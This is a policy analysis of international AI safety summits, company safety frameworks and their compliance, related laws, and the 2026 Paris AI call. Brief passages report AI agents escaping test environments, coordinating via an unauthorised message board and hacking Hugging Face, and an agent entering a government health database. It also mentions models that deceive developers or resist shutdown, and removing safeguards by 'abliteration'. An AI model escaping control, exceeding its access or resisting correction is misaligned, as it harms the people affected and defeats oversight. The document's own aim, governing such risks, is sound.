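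That prediction held up well. The New Delhi summit also had some of the pageantry. New India Samachar celebrated a Guinness World Record for 250,946 people taking a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours, and Nolan's headline mentioned a "$200 billion boost" alongside the declaration. Hickok and colleagues compare the summits to trade shows.

Csernatoni faulted the first two summits for failing to reach a binding agreement to pause high-risk development. That was a demanding standard, since neither host had set out to negotiate one. Governments had failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons after twelve years of talks, so they were not going to write a treaty on frontier AI in two days. She also accepted that voluntary commitments matter when a technology is new, and thought summits were well placed to bring the right people together and press for treaties.

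Velasco and colleagues made the opposing case shortly before the Paris summit. They argued that because the summits recurred, participants at one could set work for the next, as when companies in Seoul agreed to present their safety frameworks in Paris. They also argued that the involvement of national leaders gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that the summits let rival countries build a common understanding of the evidence, and that China took part productively at a high level.

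These defenders were close to the process. The memo's many contributors included Bengio, who chairs the safety report, and employees of Google DeepMind. Organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop that led to it. The defenders acknowledged that political attention could wane and the focus could drift as other forums multiplied.

The drift happened within weeks. The word "frontier" does not appear in the Paris or New Delhi declarations, so governments' joint attention to the most capable models lasted only two summits. Regular meetings have still kept leaders talking about AI and given Bengio's report a target date. Company pledges made alongside the summits continued to cover the most capable models, and governments returned to the subject in November 2026, when France launched the 2026 Paris AI call with a much smaller group of countries.

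The Nuclear Security Summits kept the same narrow subject for six years, largely because one country had started them and stayed in charge of the preparations. The AI summits have had a different lead host every time. As a result, they have not depended on a single leader, and they continued after Britain lost interest in signing the declarations and the United States changed course. But the changes of host have also allowed the subject to change each time.

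### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates on 6 July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Rösti spoke there for about 40 countries that belong to the Freedom Online Coalition and called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" governance, in the words of Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Campaigners can hold the Geneva summit to the same standard, though he was addressing the UN. He also wants developing countries to take part fully in AI.

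The gap after the New Delhi summit will be sixteen months, the longest so far. The first three gaps were roughly six, nine and twelve months. That is a long wait for a series whose defenders value its regularity, particularly when new AI models appear every few months.

For the 2027 Geneva summit, the Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. The second priority could cover frontier AI but does not mention it. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of carrying out its aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports an expected cost of almost six million francs and says that sponsors are to have no influence. Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament,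 wrote in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) that Geneva must achieve more than a nice group photo.

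## Company commitments made at AI summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk and publish them by the Paris summit in February 2025. About ten had published something by then, but governments did not present their proposals for thresholds in Paris. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have since made parts of the companies' promises compulsory.

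### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has granted such access, though they can easily check whether it has published a document by a certain date.

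Sixteen companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More companies joined before the Paris summit, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

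Each company committed to publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what a framework should contain. The company has to assess the risks of its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them, and describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

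Suppose a company decides that none of its models may give an untrained person enough help to make a dangerous virus. It tests a new model and finds that the model can give that much help. Under its framework, the company might train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks them and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. It then tests the model again, and if experts can still get the dangerous answers, the company must keep working on the safeguards or cancel the release.

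In that example, the company itself chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments and outside experts contribute only "as appropriate". The commitments therefore resemble the separate pledges in the five-state example more than a common standard, because a cautious company and a careless one can both comply while setting very different thresholds.

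Several other phrases give companies discretion. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by explaining that none do. They may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that most of the text no longer applies to it.

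### The Paris deadline

The Seoul organisers used the next summit as a deadline for companies, as the organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits had done for governments. Executives would meet the same ministers in Paris, and journalists could compare rival frameworks. The UK government reported at the time that Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

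The dates suggest that the deadline worked. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, and Google DeepMind published a revised version of its own on 4 February. Amazon published its framework on 10 February, the day the summit opened, and xAI published a draft the same day. The companies had had almost nine months, and they are unlikely to have all published within a week of each other without a deadline.

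The frameworks received little attention at the Paris summit. France had not drafted the Seoul commitments and wanted to talk about investment. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the company frameworks in hotels around the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticised the French organisers for ignoring the Seoul commitments they were supposed to build on. Companies were under pressure to publish by the summit date, but no government there asked them to explain what they had written or why they had written nothing.

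### Who complied

The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit that monitors AI companies, compared each company's published policies with the commitments made at the Seoul summit and graded each one. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled at least one component. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, uses the Midas Project's tracker to report that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had not met them.

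Even among the companies that complied, the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Six companies got an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This is a serious weakness because the Seoul text requires that people be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many of the frameworks did address the dangers that worry safety researchers most, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

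The grades are one campaign group's opinion, and another reader might move a company from "partly" to "fully". The number of companies with no framework is harder to dispute. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, counted only twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, had joined later. The six original signatories that had published nothing were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Almost all the companies that published a framework did so by the deadline, and afterwards there was little to make the others catch up.

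In late 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so better frameworks were possible using existing practices. SaferAI wants strict regulation and chose demanding criteria, but it identified specific gaps. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or defined the point at which it would pause development.

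| Who checked | What they measured | When | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Midas Project | Whether the first sixteen companies met every part of the commitments | February 2025 | Six did, four partly, six did not |
| METR | Which companies had published a framework | December 2025 | Twelve, including ten of the first sixteen |
| SaferAI | Quality of the twelve frameworks, against 65 criteria | Late 2025 | 8% to 35% |

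Governments fulfilled a much larger share of their pledges from the first Nuclear Security Summit, but they chose their own pledges and reported on their own progress. The AI companies all had the same task, and outsiders assessed their compliance. Six of the sixteen companies complied fully, which is a poor result but probably a more reliable figure than the governments' self-reported one.

### Following a framework, and rewriting it

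A company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it. The clearest cases of companies acting on theirs came in 2025. In May, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies acted even though the extra filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate scientists. But both had adopted frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and would probably have made the same decisions without it.

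In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The Seoul text calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on each new model, so Google could dispute the charge. xAI said in February 2025 that it would finish its draft framework within three months, but it took six.

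Companies have also revised their frameworks, as the Seoul text allows, and some changes made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and said more about models that might resist attempts to correct them or switch them off.

Other changes loosened the promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It set conditions, including that it would announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version no longer committed it to do so regardless of what other developers did, and introduced regular public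 risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

That argument has some force, and it resembles the case in the five-state example where pledges depend on the least willing state. But the Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition. Their strongest commitment was the promise not to develop or deploy a model that cannot be made safe, and it was meant for when a company would be tempted to go ahead. Both companies followed the Seoul procedure for revisions by explaining their changes publicly, but the changes weakened the main promise they had made.

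### From company frameworks to law

Several people who welcomed the commitments in 2024 expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio said the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for regulation in individual countries.

The European Union acted first, with an AI Act that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. In July 2025 a group of independent experts, with Bengio among the chairs, completed a code of practice that describes how to do so. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but must obey the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety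 and security, and Meta refused.

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The table compares the Seoul text with the European code and the Californian law.

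| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Publish one | Write one and send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed | Publish one and comply with it |
| Thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company, which must justify them to the AI Office | Set by the company |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | No duty to stop |
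| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Explain them to the AI Office | Publish them, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

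Both texts kept the basic design from Seoul, in which each company writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds. California left out the promise to stop, but it added a rule the companies had not offered, under which breaking a published framework can be illegal. The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. Vague wording, which a year earlier had only lowered companies' grades, could now decide a legal case. This gives outsiders a better reason to demand precision and gives companies a reason to promise less.

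Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and collected the companies' promises, passed no such law in the following year. Its new government promised in 2024 to regulate the development of the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues reviewed British policy in 2025.

### What would have happened without Seoul?

Safety frameworks predate the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened, perhaps with the summit in mind. The three companies with the most advanced models at the time therefore did not need the commitments to adopt a framework.

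The laws also had other origins. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their promises in Seoul. In California, state senator Scott Wiener had introduced a bill in February 2024 that would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener wrote the milder law that passed a year later. Even without the companies' promises, Europe would almost certainly have regulated the most capable models, and California would very probably have kept trying.

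The Seoul summit's effect is easier to see among companies that had no comparable framework beforehand. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere and G42 each published one around the deadline. Some might eventually have done so to satisfy European law, but they are unlikely to have all done it within the same few weeks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Their promises on testing and transparency resemble parts of the Seoul text, though most of the companies had not been in Seoul. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, their signatures are better evidence of a spreading norm than another signature from a founding member, although the Chinese alliance may have drawn on domestic policy as much as on the summit.

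Wide adoption then made legislation easier. According to the opening findings of California's law, major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently. A company can't easily call a legal duty unworkable when it has promised to do the same thing voluntarily, and because of the Seoul summit, lawmakers could point to about a dozen companies rather than three. The summit probably brought the laws forward a little and influenced their design, for better and worse. Like the Seoul commitments, the laws have the weakness that companies choose their own thresholds.

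### The 2026 Paris AI call

After the Seoul summit, company pledges focused less on severe risks, much as the governments' declarations did. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers promised to share statistics on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security addressed severe risks again. President Emmanuel Macron launched it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The call is a single text for governments and companies, whereas the Seoul summit produced a separate text for each.

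The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork". It also credits a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the appeal for stronger human oversight covered in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. According to that article, leaders of more than twenty countries had issued the appeal on 21 September, but France had not signed it.

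The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The risks they listed were cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems, all of which the Paris and New Delhi declarations had left out. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. These measures would be useful because companies currently test their models in different ways and outsiders struggle to compare the results. But nobody is responsible for building the framework or the repository, and neither has a deadline. The table below lists the other main clauses of the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

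| Subject | Who commits | What they commit to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | Support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Implement them for model operations "within their control", including in training and internal use |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | Acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it |
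| Incident reporting | Governments, researchers and developers | "Recognize the value" of shared categories and timely information |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer secure and confidential channels |
| Liability | Governments | Recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |

The clause on independent evaluation contains more qualifications than the table can show. Developers will support outside evaluation "as appropriate", a condition the clause states twice, and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few evaluators see its models for a few days could therefore comply without changing anything. An earlier, much stricter sentence commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent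 evaluation. However, this commitment applies only where a national authority has set a standard, and in many countries none has.

The promise of shutdown mechanisms is the firmest that developers made, because it is not qualified by "where appropriate". It also covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally, where a dangerous system might first cause trouble and the public would be least likely to hear of it. However, the clause only requires companies to have a way of stopping a model and does not say when they must use it. The Seoul text did tie its promise to stop to a threshold, although each company chose its own.

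The phrase "within their control" excludes models that other people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, and nobody can switch off every copy. People can also strip out a model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Developers acknowledged this risk but promised no specific measure against it. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both signed, depend heavily on open models and may not have accepted any stronger wording.

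In the heading of the clause on incidents, the signatories declare themselves "committed to" reporting and early warning, but the detailed sentences only recognise the value of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No signatory has to tell any particular body about an incident within a set time. For the largest developers, the clause adds little to what Californian and European rules already require. It could matter more for governments that have no such law and would otherwise learn about an incident from the news. The clause also covers warning signs that appear before any harm, which companies are tempted to keep to themselves.

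The whistleblower clause commits governments to giving employees a confidential way to raise concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A government can set up a reporting channel quickly, but protecting people from dismissal or lawsuits usually takes legislation. France, Finland and the Netherlands can rely on EU rules for much of this, while other signatories may have to write new ones. Developers only recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect their internal researchers, and did not promise to refrain from retaliation.

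### Who signed, and who did not

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Both lists include nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations, among them SaferAI and Bengio's research group LawZero. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) counted representatives of eight countries at the meeting, so some states may have signed without taking part. The text was open to further endorsements,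 so later lists may be longer.

The wording was apparently not quite settled either. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas where the signatories urgently want results, but the Canadian version omits the word, and no version specifies who would do the verifying.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had nevertheless joined the discussion. Amazon, xAI and South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, are also missing from both lists. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google had accepted both the Seoul commitments and the European code, so a general dislike of such texts probably does not explain its absence.

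Several of the companies that did sign do not develop frontier models. Synthesia makes video software, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models built by others. The promises addressed to frontier developers therefore fall mostly on Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser degree on Microsoft and a few smaller firms. They cover a meaningful share of the world's most capable models, much larger than five companies out of sixteen would suggest, but not Google's models or any from China.

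### Too weak, or a place to start?

The French AI safety centre CeSIA criticised the 2026 Paris AI call for lacking enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Earlier that year, in an article about the New Delhi summit, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA had argued more broadly that voluntary principles end up abandoned, bypassed or ignored without an international agency for AI. It wants an agency modelled on the IAEA that would set common red lines and check whether companies respect them.

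Macron argued that AI already poses "real risks to our collective security" and that governments, companies and researchers have to act together. The reason given in the text is that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Companies also have a commercial reason to want common rules, because a firm that sells in many countries would rather pass one set of tests than a different set in each. The signatories asked for a "predictable regulatory framework". Supporters of the call include people who want binding law, such as Bengio and the staff of SaferAI, so the two sides are closer than they look.

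Some companies have published no framework and others have loosened theirs, which gives CeSIA good grounds for its view of voluntary promises. But legislators in Brussels and Sacramento found the voluntary frameworks useful when writing binding rules, and this is the best reason to sign a weak text. The frameworks were useful because companies had committed in Seoul to produce a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could see which of them had done so. The 2026 Paris AI call has no equivalent. The closest candidate is its public repository of test results, and the call's supporters could still set a deadline for that.

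## Whether the nuclear summit method can work for AI

The Nuclear Security Summits did best with pledges to remove uranium or plutonium by a set date. Six conditions helped governments make and keep such pledges. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each condition holds for AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear material, 2010 to 2016 | Frontier AI | Military AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
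| Known remedies | Yes | For some risks | Mostly |
| Countable, irreversible actions | Yes, for removals | Some countable, few irreversible | Few of either |
| States in control | Mostly | Companies, mostly | Yes, as buyers and users |
| Shared enemy | Terrorists | Terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems | Often each other |
| Powerful host | United States | None so far | None so far |
| Institutions ready to take over | Several, with mixed results | New and weak | Any state can block the main one |

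### Testing the conditions

In 2010 specialists already knew how to make nuclear material safer, and leaders mainly had to approve the work and pay for it. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for losing control of a frontier model. On 29 November 2026 the director and research director of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. A summit cannot get leaders to approve a solution that does not exist, but it can promote measures that developers know how to take, such as protecting model weights from theft. Military AI is in a better position, because armed forces know how to test equipment, train its users and carry out legal reviews, though their governments disagree about how much human control to require.

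Holgate wrote that many of the nuclear summits' commitments were irreversible. A frontier AI company, however, can loosen its safety framework whenever it likes. Releasing a model's weights is the most obviously irreversible act in frontier AI, because the company cannot recall the copies, but it increases the risk.

Governments could at least count hardware. Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge, pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A count of chips shows who could train a powerful model but not whether the model is safe. The count would also become less useful if developers learned to build such models with far less computing power.

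Governments owned or regulated the material they discussed at the nuclear summits, whereas private companies own most frontier AI models. An American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it, and ruled out mandatory licensing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that the government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, so Washington can intervene when it wants to. Governments have more direct control over military AI, since they decide what their own forces buy and how they use it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their products.

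Every government at the nuclear summits could agree to oppose terrorists. Frontier AI has a partial equivalent in AI systems that escape their developers' control. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months later, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI by November. Their statements used different terms for the subject. The American one, quoted beside the Chinese one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI", short for super intelligence, because President Trump dislikes the term AI.

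China and the United States are competing to build the strongest models. No government at the nuclear summits gained an advantage over a rival by guarding its uranium badly, but a country that skips safety tests may get a better model sooner. In military AI, the rival is often another government at the same summit. Agreement there is most likely on preventing accidents that neither side wants. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

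No host in 2026 has the combination of popularity, money and diplomatic reach that Obama's government used to obtain nuclear pledges. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN in 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). Washington does bring governments together for other purposes, and 34 countries joined it in June 2026 in a statement that favoured a pro-growth approach to AI. China persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization, but none of them was Western. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented his country as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain may be able to bring rivals together, but it has less to offer them than the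 United States had in 2010.

The nuclear summits passed their work to established institutions, which mostly continued what they were already doing. The bodies that could take over from AI summits are younger. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a three-year remit, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a mandate for only one more session. The institutes that test frontier models have staff and expertise, but their network did not include China in early 2025. Autonomous weapons are discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any party can block a decision.

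Few steps in governing frontier AI are like shipping uranium out of a country, which a leader has to approve only once. Most of what participants could commit to at a summit, such as testing, monitoring and storing model weights securely, needs money and attention every year. Governments found it hardest to sustain that kind of work after the nuclear summits ended.

### A gift basket for AI incidents

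Incident reporting is a good candidate for a joint pledge. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, reports that experts named it among the most feasible areas for cooperation. They considered sharing computing power or the details of advanced models the least feasible.

Suppose a group of governments launched such a pledge at the Geneva summit in June 2027. Each would name an office to receive reports and ask developers on its territory to report serious incidents within 15 days, already the longest period California's law and the European code allow. All would use the same definition of a serious incident, which would include, for example, the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape from a test environment. The governments would send summaries, without trade secrets, to a shared register.

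The most likely signatories are the nine states on the Dutch list for the 2026 Paris AI call, which have already recognised the value of sharing such information. Other EU members could join with little extra work because their developers already have reporting duties. OpenAI and Anthropic might sign as companies. The US government probably would not sign, but organisers could admit California as a public authority, as France admitted local authorities to the 2018 Paris cyber call. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues.

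Comparing the register with a list of incidents that outsiders compile independently would be a better measure than counting reports. A country with no reports may have careful companies or companies that don't report their incidents. Suppose journalists and researchers find 10 serious incidents in a year, and 6 are already in the register. This suggests that the register contains about 60% of all serious incidents. If it lists 30, the real total is about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, and companies failed to report about 20. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The 60% is probably too high, since the incidents that outsiders notice most easily are also the hardest for a company to hide.

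A small team could run the register, perhaps at the OECD, which has a system for classifying AI incidents. A separate organisation should compile the outside list, as campaigners do for landmines, because governments may not want to embarrass their own companies. Neither group could search a company's files, so they would depend partly on whistleblowers.

The pledge would be much less useful if the leading AI powers, the United States and China, stayed out. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%, though computing power is only a rough guide to where incidents will happen.

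| Who takes part | Share of that computing power covered, at most |
| --- | --- |
| Every country except the United States and China | 10% |
| The same countries, plus companies with half of the American computing power | 48% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% |
| Every country except China | 85% |

Signatures from companies could therefore make up for much of what would be lost if the United States refused to sign. Victims can also report incidents without American participation, as Australia's prime minister did in September 2026 when he revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. The register would still miss incidents that a non-signing company contained internally, including near misses that could help others avoid the same mistake. The United States and China might exchange some of this information through their own channel,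 but other countries would not necessarily see it.

The leading company's absence would weaken a joint pledge on outside evaluation more than one on incident reporting. Evaluators cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's consent, so if the leading company refused, they might see only weaker models. That company could also release its model while its competitors waited for test results. Reporting an incident does not delay a release, but it can damage the reporting company's reputation while a competitor that hides its incidents looks safer. Officials might therefore have to keep some reports confidential at first.

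### Repairing the summit series

Velasco and colleagues published their proposals for the AI summit series shortly before the 2025 Paris summit. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, now directs Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Proposal | How it would work | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tracks | A core group discusses advanced AI; a wider group discusses public benefits | Frontier AI dropping off the agenda | Resentment among countries outside the core |
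| Hosting by bid | Core countries bid and vote two years ahead, alternating between regions | Uncertainty about the next host | An advantage for richer countries |
| Three hosts working together | The previous, current and next hosts agree on a plan for several years | Each host starting afresh | Each host's final say over its own summit |
| A small permanent team | Some staff stay on from one summit to the next | Nobody keeping track of promises | No power to make governments answer |
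| Interim meetings | Ministers and technical staff meet between annual summits | Long gaps and missing progress reports | Less pressure when leaders are absent |

The two tracks would probably have made the most difference, because India could have held its large, inclusive summit in New Delhi while a smaller group continued the work on thresholds for severe risk. But the suggested core group of fifteen countries and the European Union has no member from Africa or Latin America. Because only core members could host, alternating hosts by region would skip both until the group expanded. Velasco and colleagues want regular reviews and published criteria for membership, such as a country's AI capabilities, so an excluded government would at least know why it was left out.

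Three cooperating hosts and a permanent team could have reminded ministers in Paris that their threshold proposals were due, but the French government could still have left the subject out. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that sustained political will matters more than any particular design.

Belfield proposed in 2024 that the summits gradually develop safeguards, or common safety standards similar to those of the IAEA. Governments would first agree on thresholds and on what developers must do when a model reaches one. A monitoring body would then check whether companies had published what they promised and compare their claims with independent test results. Later it might use cryptography to monitor chips remotely, and inspect data centres. Countries would have a strong reason to take part, because only those with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

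This plan goes further than the redesign of the summits, because it would replace the thresholds companies choose with common ones and have somebody check them. But it stalled early, when the ministers' threshold proposals did not appear in Paris. The chip rule would also need support from the United States, whose government opposes global governance of AI. Critics had objected that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about nuclear dangers in the 1950s. Belfield replied that testing the models would supply the missing evidence. There is much more evidence now than in 2024, yet the US government has become less willing to accept international rules, so evidence alone has not been enough.

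### Connecting summits to the UN and the G20

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, avoids the problem of choosing which countries to invite, because all 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead on AI governance. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

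That difference helps explain why universal meetings produce broad agendas. Many governments have few AI experts and little computing power, and want help with both before they discuss frontier models. In a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is the last the General Assembly has authorised so far.

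France took frontier AI to a more powerful body, the UN Security Council, on 23 September, while it held the Council's presidency. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted rapid incident reporting, and common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A treaty already bans those weapons, so governments could easily accept such a ban, but it would add little unless they also agreed on how to check models.

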